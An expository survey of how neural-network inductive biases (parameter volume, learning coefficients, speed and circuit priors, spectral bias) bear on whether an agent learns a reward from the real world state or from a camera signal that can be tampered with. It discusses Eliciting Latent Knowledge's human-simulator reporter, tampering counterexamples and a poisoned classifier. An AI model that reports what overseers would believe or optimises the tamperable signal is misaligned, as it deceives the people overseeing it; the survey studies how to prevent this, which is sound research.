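When a large network computes a simple function, much of the network is unused, and many of the weights in the unused parts can take any value. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a theorem about networks whose weights can each take a fixed number of values, including zero.

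Take a network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output. It has 101,000 weights, and suppose each can take 256 values. Suppose also that a much smaller network, with only ten hidden units, can compute the target function. The large network computes it too if:

- ten of its units have the same incoming and outgoing weights as the small network's units, which fixes 1,010 weights
- the other 990 units have outgoing weights of zero, so that nothing they compute reaches the output

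Only 2,000 weights have to be right and the other 99,000 can have any value, so random weights produce the function with a probability of at least 256^(−2,000), or 2^(−16,000). If a function needs all 1,000 units and only one arrangement of weights computes it, apart from reordering the units, its probability is about 2^(−800,000).

Buzaglo and colleagues use this to work out how many examples a guesser needs. If random weights match the target function with probability p, a guesser finds it after about 1/p attempts. In effect, the guesser picks from a list of about 1/p functions that existed before it saw any data, and the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the list's length. With probability at least 1 − δ, the guesser's error on new examples is below ε once the number of examples exceeds

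[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

In the example above, about 222,000 examples are enough to be 99% sure of an error below 5%. A standard bound that counts every weight in the large network would require about 11 million.

This explains why guessing can work, but it is less useful for comparing two functions that both fit. The theorem gives only a minimum for each function's volume, so a function with a lower minimum might still have the larger volume if many other circuits compute it.

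Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, points out that redundancy also explains why random bits favour short programs. Suppose every string of 1,000 bits has equal weight, and a program occupies the first 100 bits and never reads the rest. Then 2^900 strings encode that program, but only 2^500 encode a given 500-bit program. This suggests a parallel with neural networks, but Ebtekar and colleagues caution that narrow networks correspond to small circuits, which are not quite the same as short programs. They consider it an open question whether the volume bias extends to all short programs.

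### The learning coefficient

In most networks the weights vary almost continuously, so we can't simply count settings. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, instead describes how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the allowed error gets smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose average loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε,

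V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a factor that changes much more slowly. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means a simpler solution.

An unnecessary hidden unit shows how redundancy lowers the coefficient. Suppose the unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, both between −1 and 1, and only their product affects the output. The error is then (ab)², so either weight can take any value in that range as long as the other is close enough to zero. About 5.6% of all pairs of weights keep the error within 0.0001. If the error were a² + b², both weights would have to be close to zero, and only about 0.008% of pairs would stay within that limit. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second. More generally, a network with N weights has a coefficient of N/2 if every small change to the weights raises the loss quadratically, and redundancy lowers the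 coefficient below that.

The coefficient matters for learning because more data makes the allowed error smaller. Losses and differences in weight are easiest to compare in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Under Bayes' rule, each nat of total loss divides a setting's weight by e, or about 2.7. With n examples, a setting whose average loss is more than about 1/n above the best one nearby therefore loses most of its weight. The region that still counts has a volume of about (1/n)^λ, and if the average loss there is L, its total weight is roughly e^(−F), where

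F = nL + λ ln n

This quantity is the free energy, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With a million examples, ln n is about 13.8, so a coefficient lower by 5 is worth about 69 nats, or odds of 10^30 to 1. That is an enormous preference, but a difference in average loss of only 0.00007 nats per example cancels it. With the same two gaps and other amounts of data, the balance changes:

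| Examples | Advantage of the lower coefficient | Cost of the higher loss | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 58 nats | 7 nats | Lower coefficient |
| 1 million | 69 nats | 70 nats | About even |
| 10 million | 81 nats | 700 nats | Lower loss |

In the box and camera example, very few camera errors could cancel the world-state hypothesis's advantage. Suppose the camera misreads the box on ten days out of a million, and each of those days favours the signal hypothesis by a thousand to one. Together, those days favour the signal hypothesis by 69 nats, enough to cancel a coefficient advantage of 5 for the world-state hypothesis.

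If there are no accidents, the losses are equal and the odds are n^5 to 1, so they grow with more data. As noted earlier, ordinary days don't change the odds between two exact hypotheses, but here each region of weights contains many slightly different functions. Every ordinary day rules out a few of them, and the region with the lower coefficient loses less of its volume. The growth can't continue indefinitely in a real network, because computers store weights with limited precision.

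### Volume as a measure of compression

The volume around a solution also determines how much a network can be compressed. If the receiver knows the distribution of the network's starting weights, the sender only has to specify some setting in the region that behaves almost identically to the trained network. This takes roughly −log₂(p) bits, where p is that region's share of the volume. Each halving of the allowed error adds λ bits, where λ is the learning coefficient, so a solution with a low learning coefficient takes fewer bits to describe precisely.

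Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured this kind of volume in real networks. They moved a trained network's weights in random directions and estimated the volume from how far the weights could go before the outputs changed by more than a set amount. A simple version of this method gives estimates millions of orders of magnitude too small, because random directions usually miss the rare ones in which the weights can move a long way. They improved the method by favouring directions that affect the loss less, using information that common optimisers already collect during training.

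For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated that random starting weights would have a one in 10^(360 million) chance of producing nearly the same behaviour as the trained model. That corresponds to a description about 1.2 billion bits long. The estimated volume shrank during training, as one would expect if the model was learning more and so needing a longer description.

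Another experiment, by Scherlis and Belrose, is closer to the problem of two reward hypotheses. They trained an image classifier normally and trained a "poisoned" copy that also learned to do badly on a separate set of images. The two networks performed equally well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned one ended with a smaller volume, even when volume was measured using only those ordinary images. So measuring volume can reveal a difference between networks that perform equally well on the training data. This result calls for caution, however, because the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training and the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps.

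These measurements don't confirm the learning coefficient itself. As Scherlis and Belrose tightened the allowed change in outputs, the volume shrank at the rate expected of a network with no redundancy, which implies a higher learning coefficient than other researchers have found. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they constrained the outputs, not just the loss, or because they weighted parameter settings by the starting distribution.

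### A bound that holds on unfamiliar data

The usual results of singular learning theory, like the error bounds above, assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Bushnaq derives a bound without this assumption. It applies to a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels, starts with equal weight on every setting in a range, and updates by Bayes' rule after each example. For any setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected error over N examples, measured in bits, is at most

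C(w*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w*

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the share of volume taken up by parameter settings whose predictions match those of w* to within ε on every possible input. Requiring a match on every input lets the bound cover unfamiliar data. Ordinary singular learning theory requires only good average performance on the training distribution.

Suppose some parameter setting implements the signal hypothesis and predicts every reward perfectly, and C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.001 bits. Over a million examples, the learner's total error is at most 2,000 bits, or an average of 0.002 bits per example. The bound holds even if someone starts holding up the paper halfway through.

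But the bound limits only the total error, not when the errors occur. A learner that gives the signal hypothesis odds of one in a million is off by about 20 bits the first time it sees the paper, well within the 2,000 allowed. Its behaviour on that first day still depends on the relative volumes of the two hypotheses. The bound also assumes that the learner keeps updating, so it is much less reassuring about a network whose weights developers freeze before anyone holds up the paper.

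Bushnaq also asks whether one could convert between volume and program length, and states two conjectures. Both involve a bounded universal computer, which has limited memory and running time.

- **From networks to programs:** a learner that uses programs predicts about as well as any given network setting, with an extra cost of C(w*, ε) plus the length of a program that describes the network's architecture.
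- **From programs to networks:** a learner that uses network weights predicts about as well as any given program, with an extra cost of the program's length plus the number of bits needed to build the bounded computer inside the network.

Bushnaq guesses that something like the conversion from networks to programs is possible, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network. Bushnaq considers the other conjecture generally false, because many architectures can't simulate a universal computer and the definition of a network here is broad enough to include families of polynomials.

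The conversion from programs to networks might still work for architectures that can simulate such a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate reasoning. Bushnaq tried to prove this and found it hard to ensure that unused weights could take any value without interfering with the computation. In these attempts, the program's length kept being multiplied by a factor greater than 1. For a program of 10,000 bits, even a factor of 1.01 adds 100 bits, five times the 20-bit gap between reward hypotheses in the earlier examples. Even if both conjectures were true, switching between networks and programs could easily change which of two similar hypotheses is shorter, just as switching between programming languages can.

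### Whether gradient descent follows volume

*Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) describes a direct test that Mingard ran with Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis in 2021. They repeatedly trained a three-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, sorted into two classes, each time starting from random weights and training until it made no errors. They recorded the trained network's answers on 100 test images and treated each list of 100 answers as a function. For comparison, they drew functions from the Bayesian posterior of an infinitely wide version of the network, which has a convenient mathematical form. They took about 100,000 samples with each method.

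The two methods gave very similar results. Functions that were common under one were generally common under the other, and a single function, with one wrong answer, accounted for about half of the samples from each. The average error rates were 1.88% and 1.61%.

The match was not exact, though. Gradient descent tended to find functions with a high Bayesian probability even more often than that probability would suggest. Optimiser settings also mattered. With the optimiser Adam, a larger batch of examples per step raised the average error from 2.20% to 2.67%.

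Mingard's later experiments found bigger differences. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the overall scores of a trained convolutional network and its Bayesian counterpart were only 1.4 percentage points apart. Yet the Bayesian version got two images wrong about 75% of the time, while the trained networks got them wrong only about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that training had found features that the volume of functions at random initialisation doesn't capture. This matters a great deal for reward hypotheses, because the question is what a network does in one unusual situation, and two methods with the same average accuracy could still disagree there.

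In networks with very large random starting weights, training did much better than a typical posterior sample. At the largest scale, trained networks had an error rate of 9.8%, compared with 41% for individual samples. A majority vote over many samples removed almost all of the difference, so training behaved more like an average over the posterior than a single sample. If that is also true of reward hypotheses, a small advantage in volume could decide nearly every training run. With volumes split 60 to 40, individual samples would select the less common hypothesis 40% of the time, but a majority vote over many samples would almost never select it.

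Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested guessing directly, drawing random weights until a network fit a small training set. They reported that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed much of this similarity to poor starting weights. They used each method to find 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly labelled the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' starting weights, gradient descent reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guessing reached 82.8%. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same.

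Peleg and Hein explain that the original starting weights were too large. These weights made the network's outputs so large that the loss became tiny as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The gradients then almost vanished, and training stopped while some images were still very close to the decision boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer in these networks doesn't change the predicted labels.

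They also found that making networks wider helped gradient descent but had little effect on guessing, so the benefit of width seems to come from the optimiser. Extra depth made both methods worse by similar amounts, which suggests that the architecture causes the decline.

Sixteen images is a very small training set, but guessing quickly becomes impractical with more. A random labelling of 32 images in two classes is entirely correct about once in four billion attempts. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) instead used a method from statistical physics. The method takes a random walk through weight settings, avoiding combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. It eventually reaches extremely rare combinations and can estimate the volume of each. The networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, and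 the largest runs took more than 600 hours.

The table gives the test accuracy of their basic network on images of the ten digits and of ten kinds of clothing. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all parameter settings that fit the training images perfectly.

| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
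| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap generally narrows as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues argue that this reconciles the earlier results. They point to work by Yang and colleagues (2026) with larger datasets, where a typical parameter setting that fits the training data often does as well as gradient descent or better. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Pakman and colleagues' study as evidence that random search generalises well, but the study's results are more mixed than that. Gradient descent was ahead in every comparison in the study, and in a deeper network trained on digits its lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

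Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied simplified networks based on multiplying matrices. They proved that typical parameter settings that fit the data generalise well when the network is deep relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth.

Wenzel and colleagues raised a different problem in *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled carefully from the Bayesian posterior of image and text classifiers and found that its predictions were worse than those from ordinary training. Predictions improved when they sharpened the posterior, which gives the loss more influence relative to parameter volume. This suggests that ordinary training does something other than sample from the plain posterior.

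Scherlis and Belrose say it is "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. They prefer the weaker claim that the probability of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total volume, though training may favour some settings within the region over others. Weight decay complicates even this claim. In a simplified network that Mingard studied, weight decay drew training away from where most of the volume was, which made the network better at learning simple functions such as parity.

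Volume therefore seems to be a reasonable first approximation for some wide networks on easy tasks, but a poor predictor of individual answers elsewhere. Nearly all of these experiments also evaluate functions by their accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data, and that accuracy can't distinguish the two reward hypotheses.

### The box and the camera under this view

If training does favour functions that take up more volume in parameter space, it favours the hypothesis whose circuits allow more changes to their weights without changing what they compute. In the simplified example with two binary inputs, the hypotheses again tie, by the same symmetry as before.

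With real images, the world-state hypothesis may need extra weights to deal with the paper. In a network with 256 possible values per weight, each additional weight that must have one exact value makes the hypothesis's share of parameter space 256 times smaller, a penalty of 8 bits. Three such weights would shift the odds towards the signal hypothesis by a factor of about 17 million. But if the network already tracks hidden objects, the two hypotheses might differ by only a few connections. Every alternative circuit that implements a hypothesis also adds to its share of parameter space. We can't tell from a verbal description of the two hypotheses how many such circuits there are or how precisely their weights must be set.

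Researchers could measure the volumes in a given network, but they would have to choose the inputs carefully. If training never includes an obstruction, changing the part of the network that handles obstructions doesn't affect the training loss. A measurement based on that loss would count the changed networks as equivalent, including many that no longer implement the world-state hypothesis. To separate the hypotheses, the inputs must include pictures with the paper in view. Scherlis and Belrose's method can use such pictures because it compares a network's outputs with those of its altered copies and doesn't need correct labels.

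One could train some copies of a network to predict the box's number when the paper is in view and others to predict the camera's, and compare their volumes. A large difference might be clear, as it was for the poisoned classifier, but a small one would be very hard to detect. In a model the size of Pythia 31M, a 20-bit gap is less than two parts in 100 million of the estimated description length, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true values. Their method also measures only the region around one trained network, so it would miss the volume of any other circuits that implement the same hypothesis.

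## The view that training favours small or fast computations

Another view holds that training favours computations that use few operations, because real networks can perform only a limited number before producing an output. Neither program length nor parameter volume measures how long a computation takes. The Solomonoff prior, for example, gives a program of a few lines the same weight whether it finishes at once or runs for a million steps.

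A computation is small if it uses few operations in total, and fast if few of them must happen one after another. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. A machine that does one addition at a time needs 1,023 steps. A machine that adds all the numbers in pairs at the same time, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, needs ten. A bias towards fast computations would favour the second machine, while a bias towards small ones would favour neither.

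### Priors that charge for time

Levin's complexity adds a charge for running time to the length of a program. For a string x, it is

Kt(x) = min [ |p| + log₂ t(p) ]

where the minimum covers all programs p that output x, |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A 300-bit program that takes a million steps costs about 320, because log₂ of a million is about 20.

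*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) turns this measure into a prior by giving each program a weight of 2^(−|p|) / t(p). Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior, from 2002, puts more emphasis on length. It is based on a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits gets 2^(i − |p|) steps, so a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps in phase 20. A program therefore first finishes in about phase |p| + log₂ t(p), which is the value Levin's measure assigns to it. Schmidhuber's prior halves a program's weight for each phase up to the one in which it first finishes, then multiplies the result by another 2^(−|p|). Filan and colleagues show that this comes to 2^(−2|p|) / t(p), up to a constant factor, which squares the 2016 prior's penalty for length but leaves its penalty for time unchanged.

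A learner loses little accuracy by penalising running time if a fast program generates its data. Suppose a program can compute a sequence in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. A predictor using either Schmidhuber's prior or the one from Filan and colleagues then makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For sequences with a random element, Filan and colleagues prove a good bound for their own prior but not for Schmidhuber's.

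They also prove that no polynomial-time method can compute either prior, even approximately. Their proof builds a sequence that always continues with whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, a program could also generate this sequence in polynomial time, so the predictor would have to predict it with few errors. But the predictor gets every symbol wrong. An efficient learner therefore can't implement a speed prior in general, though it can resemble one on some data.

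### Networks as circuits

A Boolean circuit consists of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT, with signals passing from the inputs through the gates to the outputs. A function's circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it.

A standard neural network has much the same form as a circuit. Signals pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer does its arithmetic once. A program can loop, so 300 bits of instructions may be enough for a million steps, whereas a circuit needs separate gates for every step. If each of those steps depends on the one before and there is no shortcut, a network with 100 layers can't carry out the computation, however short the program is.

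Going from circuits to programs is easier, because a program can list the gates. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, counts at most (3T²)^T circuits with T gates, since each gate has one of three types and takes input from at most two others. Specifying a circuit of 1,000 gates therefore takes at most about 21,500 bits. So every function with a small circuit has a fairly short program, though the converse does not always hold.

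In an online comment, *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes with sth like solomonoff*, Kaarel Hänni uses this asymmetry to argue that researchers should compare networks with a prior over circuits. Networks are already like circuits, so the two might correspond precisely. Hänni doubts that networks correspond as precisely to programs, because a small program can run for a very long time. Hänni also suspects, with less confidence, that some kind of circuit prior is a better ideal of reasoning in its own right.

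An obvious objection to this view is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for finding a faster method. Training adjusts the network's weights, but its size and running time never change. A network with 100 layers takes the same time to answer whether it needs ten of them or ninety.

The reply is that, as in the volume argument, a simple function leaves much of a large network unused, so the part that computes it can still be small. This supports a bias towards small computations. It gives much less support to a bias towards fast ones, and only because a long chain of steps usually requires more weights to have the right values.

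*Proof idea*, an earlier sketch by Bushnaq, treats running time as a limit instead of a penalty. It describes Bayesian learning on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, as Solomonoff induction over programs with bounded length, running time and memory. A limit of ten thousand steps rules out a hypothesis that takes a million steps, but under a limit of ten million, that hypothesis's prior probability depends on its length and not on its running time.

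### Jacot's theorem

In March 2026, Jacot reported that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit that fits a set of data did much better than trying every circuit. Jacot argues that neural networks make the problem easier because they work with continuous numbers and only have to approximate a function.

Let C(f, ε) be the size of the smallest circuit that computes f with an average error of at most ε. If this size grows in proportion to ε^(−γ), halving the allowed error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by averaging random samples, need four times as many samples to halve their error, which corresponds to a γ of 2. Jacot calls the regime where γ is above 2 "harder than Monte Carlo". From the rate at which language models improve with more data, Jacot estimates that their γ is about 18. With a γ of 18, halving the error takes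 about 260,000 times as many gates.

In this regime, relatively small circuits can compute averages of functions. Suppose we want a circuit for the average of a thousand functions that each have a circuit of similar size. We can pick functions at random, build rough circuits for many of them, and build precise corrections for only a few. A few are enough because the corrections are small. When γ is above 2, the most precise circuits account for most of the total size, and the total is only a constant times the size of one precise circuit, however many functions we average.

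The set of functions with small circuits is therefore convex up to a constant factor, meaning that a blend of functions in the set is never far outside it. This matters because methods that improve a solution by small steps can get stuck at a bad solution on a hard search problem, but not on a convex one.

To connect circuits with networks, Jacot studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to what the previous layer produced. The simplest version of Jacot's norm on the weights is

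R = Σ |w_i| × (how strongly the output responds to w_i)

where the sum runs over every weight w_i. A large weight adds nothing if the output doesn't depend on it, whereas weight decay penalises every weight whether or not it has any effect. If R is small, we can delete most of the network. About R²/ε² connections are enough to keep the output within ε, so a network with R = 10 needs about 10,000 connections for an error of 0.1, however many it started with. This formula describes only small changes to the weights, so the theorem uses a more complicated version.

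The theorem bounds the norm from both sides. If circuits of size ε^(−ω) can approximate a function to within an error of ε, then ResNets with a correspondingly small norm can too. We can turn those ResNets back into circuits, but the circuits may have size ε^(−2ω). For example, if ω is 3 and ε is 0.1, the smallest circuit has about 1,000 gates and the recovered one may have a million. Minimising the norm therefore guarantees a circuit no larger than about the square of the smallest possible size.

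Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular. For a chain of smooth steps that each take d inputs and can be differentiated k times, the best exponent is d/k and the guaranteed one is (d + 3)/k. With six inputs and two derivatives, the exponents are 3 and 4.5, so at an error of 0.1 the guaranteed size is about 32,000 gates instead of a million.

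Both sides of the theorem also include a term for how abruptly the function's output can change. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold has a tiny circuit, but its norm can be large. So the norm depends on both circuit size and smoothness, and the next view is about smoothness.

Jacot hasn't proved that gradient descent minimises this norm. Developers don't add the norm to the loss, and the theorem's version would be awkward to add because it is hard to differentiate. Jacot hopes that convexity will lead to a proof, and early work suggests that a network may learn a large circuit one smaller circuit at a time.

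According to Jacot, a learner that looks for the smallest circuit does nearly as well as one that looks for the shortest program, except on tasks where the solution's running time is much larger than its description length. A network without loops has to learn separate weights for each stage of such a computation, even if every stage follows the same rule.

### Loops and written reasoning

Looped networks remove this disadvantage. They use the same weights in every pass, so a computation of a million steps needs no more weights than one of a thousand steps if both repeat the same rule. Program length again becomes the natural comparison for these networks, and Musat proves that the smallest weights track program length in them.

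Chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, has a similar effect. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each new token requires another pass through all the layers. A model with 100 layers can perform only 100 layer operations in sequence before its first token. If it writes 10,000 tokens and reads them back as it goes, the sequence can be a million operations long. Musat cites proofs that such models can still run any program when their weights have limited precision.

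Developers can restore a penalty on time by subtracting a little reward for each token the model writes. Suppose checking one reward hypothesis takes 10,000 tokens and checking the other takes ten. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the longer check reduces the reward by 1 point and the shorter one by 0.001. This penalty rises much faster than Levin's because it is proportional to time rather than to the logarithm of time.

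The penalty also changes the problem itself, because a model now gets more reward on ordinary days if it uses the hypothesis that requires less writing. However, a model can avoid the penalty by learning to do the check within its layers, without writing anything.

### Scoring the box and the camera

Suppose the world-state hypothesis is a 300-bit program that takes a million steps, because it has to work out what is in front of the camera and what lies behind it, and the signal hypothesis is a 320-bit program that takes a thousand steps. For circuit size, assume that each step needs one gate. These figures are made up to show how much the measures can differ.

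| Measure | World-state hypothesis | Signal hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 300 | 320 | World-state favoured by 20 bits, or about a million to one |
| Levin's complexity | 319.9 | 330.0 | World-state favoured by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 619.9 | 650.0 | World-state favoured by 30 bits, or about a billion to one |
| Circuit size | 1,000,000 gates | 1,000 gates | Signal a thousand times smaller |

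Schmidhuber's speed prior favours the slower hypothesis even more strongly than length alone does, because it doubles the 20-bit difference in length and subtracts only 10 bits for time. Schmidhuber's prior would favour the signal hypothesis only if it were about a trillion times faster, and Levin's measure only if it were about a million times faster.

Circuit size instead favours the signal hypothesis, but the ratio of sizes doesn't determine the odds, which depend on how steeply training penalises extra operations. If each extra gate halved a hypothesis's weight, the signal hypothesis would lead by 999,000 bits. If each doubling of circuit size halved the weight, it would lead by only 10 bits, too few to overcome its 20-bit disadvantage in length. None of the theorems above establishes how steep that penalty is.

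Jacot's guarantee would permit either hypothesis. If the smallest circuit that fits the data has 1,000 gates, the guarantee allows a circuit of up to about 1,000², or a million, gates, which is the size of the circuit for the world-state hypothesis. If the signal hypothesis consists of smooth steps, the tighter guarantee for such steps would rule that circuit out, ignoring constant factors.

As with parameter volume, the comparison also depends on the choice of inputs. Jacot measures a circuit's average error over a distribution of inputs. If that distribution includes only ordinary days, a circuit of 1,000 gates that reads the camera's number matches both hypotheses perfectly, so a learner trained only on such days doesn't need the larger circuit.

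### How the running times can reverse

The figures above assume an agent that starts with the camera's picture, which makes the signal hypothesis faster.

An agent that plans by simulating the future works in the other direction. It starts from the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts what happens next. It works out the number on the box first, and must then simulate light travelling from the box to the camera and the camera producing a picture to get the number the camera shows. If simulating the picture in detail takes a lot of computation, the world-state hypothesis might take a thousand steps and the signal hypothesis a million.

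With the running times swapped, circuit size favours the world-state hypothesis by a factor of a thousand, and its lead under Levin's measure grows from 10 bits to 30. Only the point where the agent starts its computation has changed, since the descriptions of the hypotheses are the same as before.

Many agents both interpret what they see and predict the results of their actions. If an agent already computes the number on the box and the number in the picture for other reasons, using either to predict reward takes almost no extra computation. A bias towards small or fast computations would then do little to favour one over the other.

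### Penalties on computation in *Eliciting latent knowledge*

The closest detailed analogue is in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after a series of actions. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

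Two kinds of reporter do equally well in training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The direct translator corresponds to the world-state hypothesis and the human simulator to the signal hypothesis, although the signal here is a person's belief and not a number. Friedl and colleagues (2026), who formalise this problem with causal diagrams, prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. Because training performance doesn't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues look for penalties on what happens inside the reporter.

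The first proposal is to penalise complexity. This fails if the predictor is large enough, because the translator may have to become more complicated as the predictor grows, while the human simulator doesn't have to.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The human simulator has to run a whole model of human reasoning to answer a single question, whereas the translator might only have to look something up. But if a large predictor tracks 10^13 variables, the translator may have to check a great many of them to answer even a simple question. The translator can, however, reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger.

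The counterexample is that reasoning like a person may not be very hard in the cases that come up in training. Some inferences take an infeasible amount of computation, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, but neither reporter could make them, so they wouldn't favour the translator. The penalty works only if the training data contain problems that are hard for the human simulator and take the translator much less computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that someone could design such a dataset, and they consider this proposal more hopeful than their earlier ones.

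*getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review on the Alignment Forum, notes that the argument also depends on what the penalty measures. If the penalty is based on circuit depth, a reporter could do a great deal of work in parallel while adding little to the penalty. A large but shallow human simulator might then avoid it.

Another of Christiano and colleagues' proposals relies on the order in which a simulation produces its results. Assuming that the predictor simulates events forward in time, they penalise the reporter for all the computation behind what it reads. They also penalise the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the earliest inputs and compute the rest itself. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has simulated the theft,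 but the human simulator cannot answer until the predictor has computed whether a person will see the rip. The translator therefore has the same advantage as the world-state hypothesis in an agent that simulates forward.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody will ever notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. So a reporter that answers as soon as it knows what people will believe can finish before the translator.

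The same can happen with the box and the camera. Suppose an agent simulates tomorrow and predicts that somebody will tape the paper in front of the lens at nine in the morning. From then on, the camera's number is certain to be 1, while the number on the box in the evening still depends on what happens during the day. The agent can therefore compute the signal hypothesis's answer first, even though it simulates forward in time. So the order of cause and effect doesn't guarantee that the world-state hypothesis is faster, and it may be slower in the situations where the two disagree.

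Christiano and colleagues also suggest comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, two situations might have nearly identical actions and videos, with the tampering obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, and the inconsistency might reveal that it is a human simulator. To avoid this, it would have to keep its answers consistent across situations it can't predict, which might take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a cheating strategy always exists and that it may take little computation when the predictor is large, but they say this argument is far from conclusive.

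Cohen and co-authors propose a penalty on memory in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). Their agent works in a closed room and learns models that predict its rewards. They want to exclude models in which the agent's actions affect reward through events outside the room, since these give the agent a reason to interfere with the outside world. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this kind needs more memory than the true one, because it must represent the outside world as well as the room. If so, a strong enough penalty on memory will eventually eliminate these models. The paper reviews some evidence that modelling a larger system takes more memory. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), relies on the same assumption.

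A memory penalty can exclude those models because they cover a larger system. It is less useful for the box and the camera, which could both be inside the room. For an agent that reads pictures, the penalty might even favour the signal hypothesis, because tracking what is behind a sheet of paper takes more memory than reading the number written on it.

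## The view that networks favour smooth functions with low sensitivity

Another view is that neural networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. This kind of simplicity depends only on how the output varies with the input, whereas program length, parameter volume and circuit size concern how a function is implemented. Much of the bias seems to come from the network's architecture, and so to exist before training starts.

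### Frequency and untrained networks

Any reasonable function is a sum of waves. Slow waves give its broad shape and fast waves add fine detail, so a smooth function is made mostly of slow ones. Networks tend to learn the slow waves first, which researchers call spectral bias. Rahaman and colleagues reported this in 2019 for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the target is a slow wave with a small, fast ripple on top, such a network fits the slow wave early and the ripple later. If the training examples are too sparse to show the ripple, the network may never learn it.

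Spectral bias describes what happens during training, so gradient descent could be the cause. To rule this out, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, studied networks that nobody had trained. They gave each network random weights, computed its output on a regular grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the result in three ways:

- the average frequency of the waves that make up the function, with larger waves counting for more
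- the average order of the polynomials that make it up, weighted in the same way (a straight line has order 1 and a parabola order 2)
- how well Lempel-Ziv compression shortens the list of outputs

The three measures agreed closely. Almost every ReLU network had low complexity, whether it had one layer or six, and even when its weights were ten times the usual size. But in networks with tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose steeply with more layers or larger weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found the same contrast for functions of seven binary inputs, where the scale of the weights barely affected the bias of ReLU networks.

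Other components also affect complexity. Residual connections reduced it to some of the lowest levels in the study. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, stopped complexity from depending on the size of the weights. Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Network width made no difference. Transformers, the design behind most language models, combine components that raise complexity with others that lower it. When Teney and colleagues swapped the units in untrained copies of GPT-2, ReLUs made the generated sequences simpler, and tanh or sine units made them more complex.

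They conclude that an architecture is biased towards a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. As an extreme case, they built a network with no bias towards any frequency. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but they found it useless in practice.

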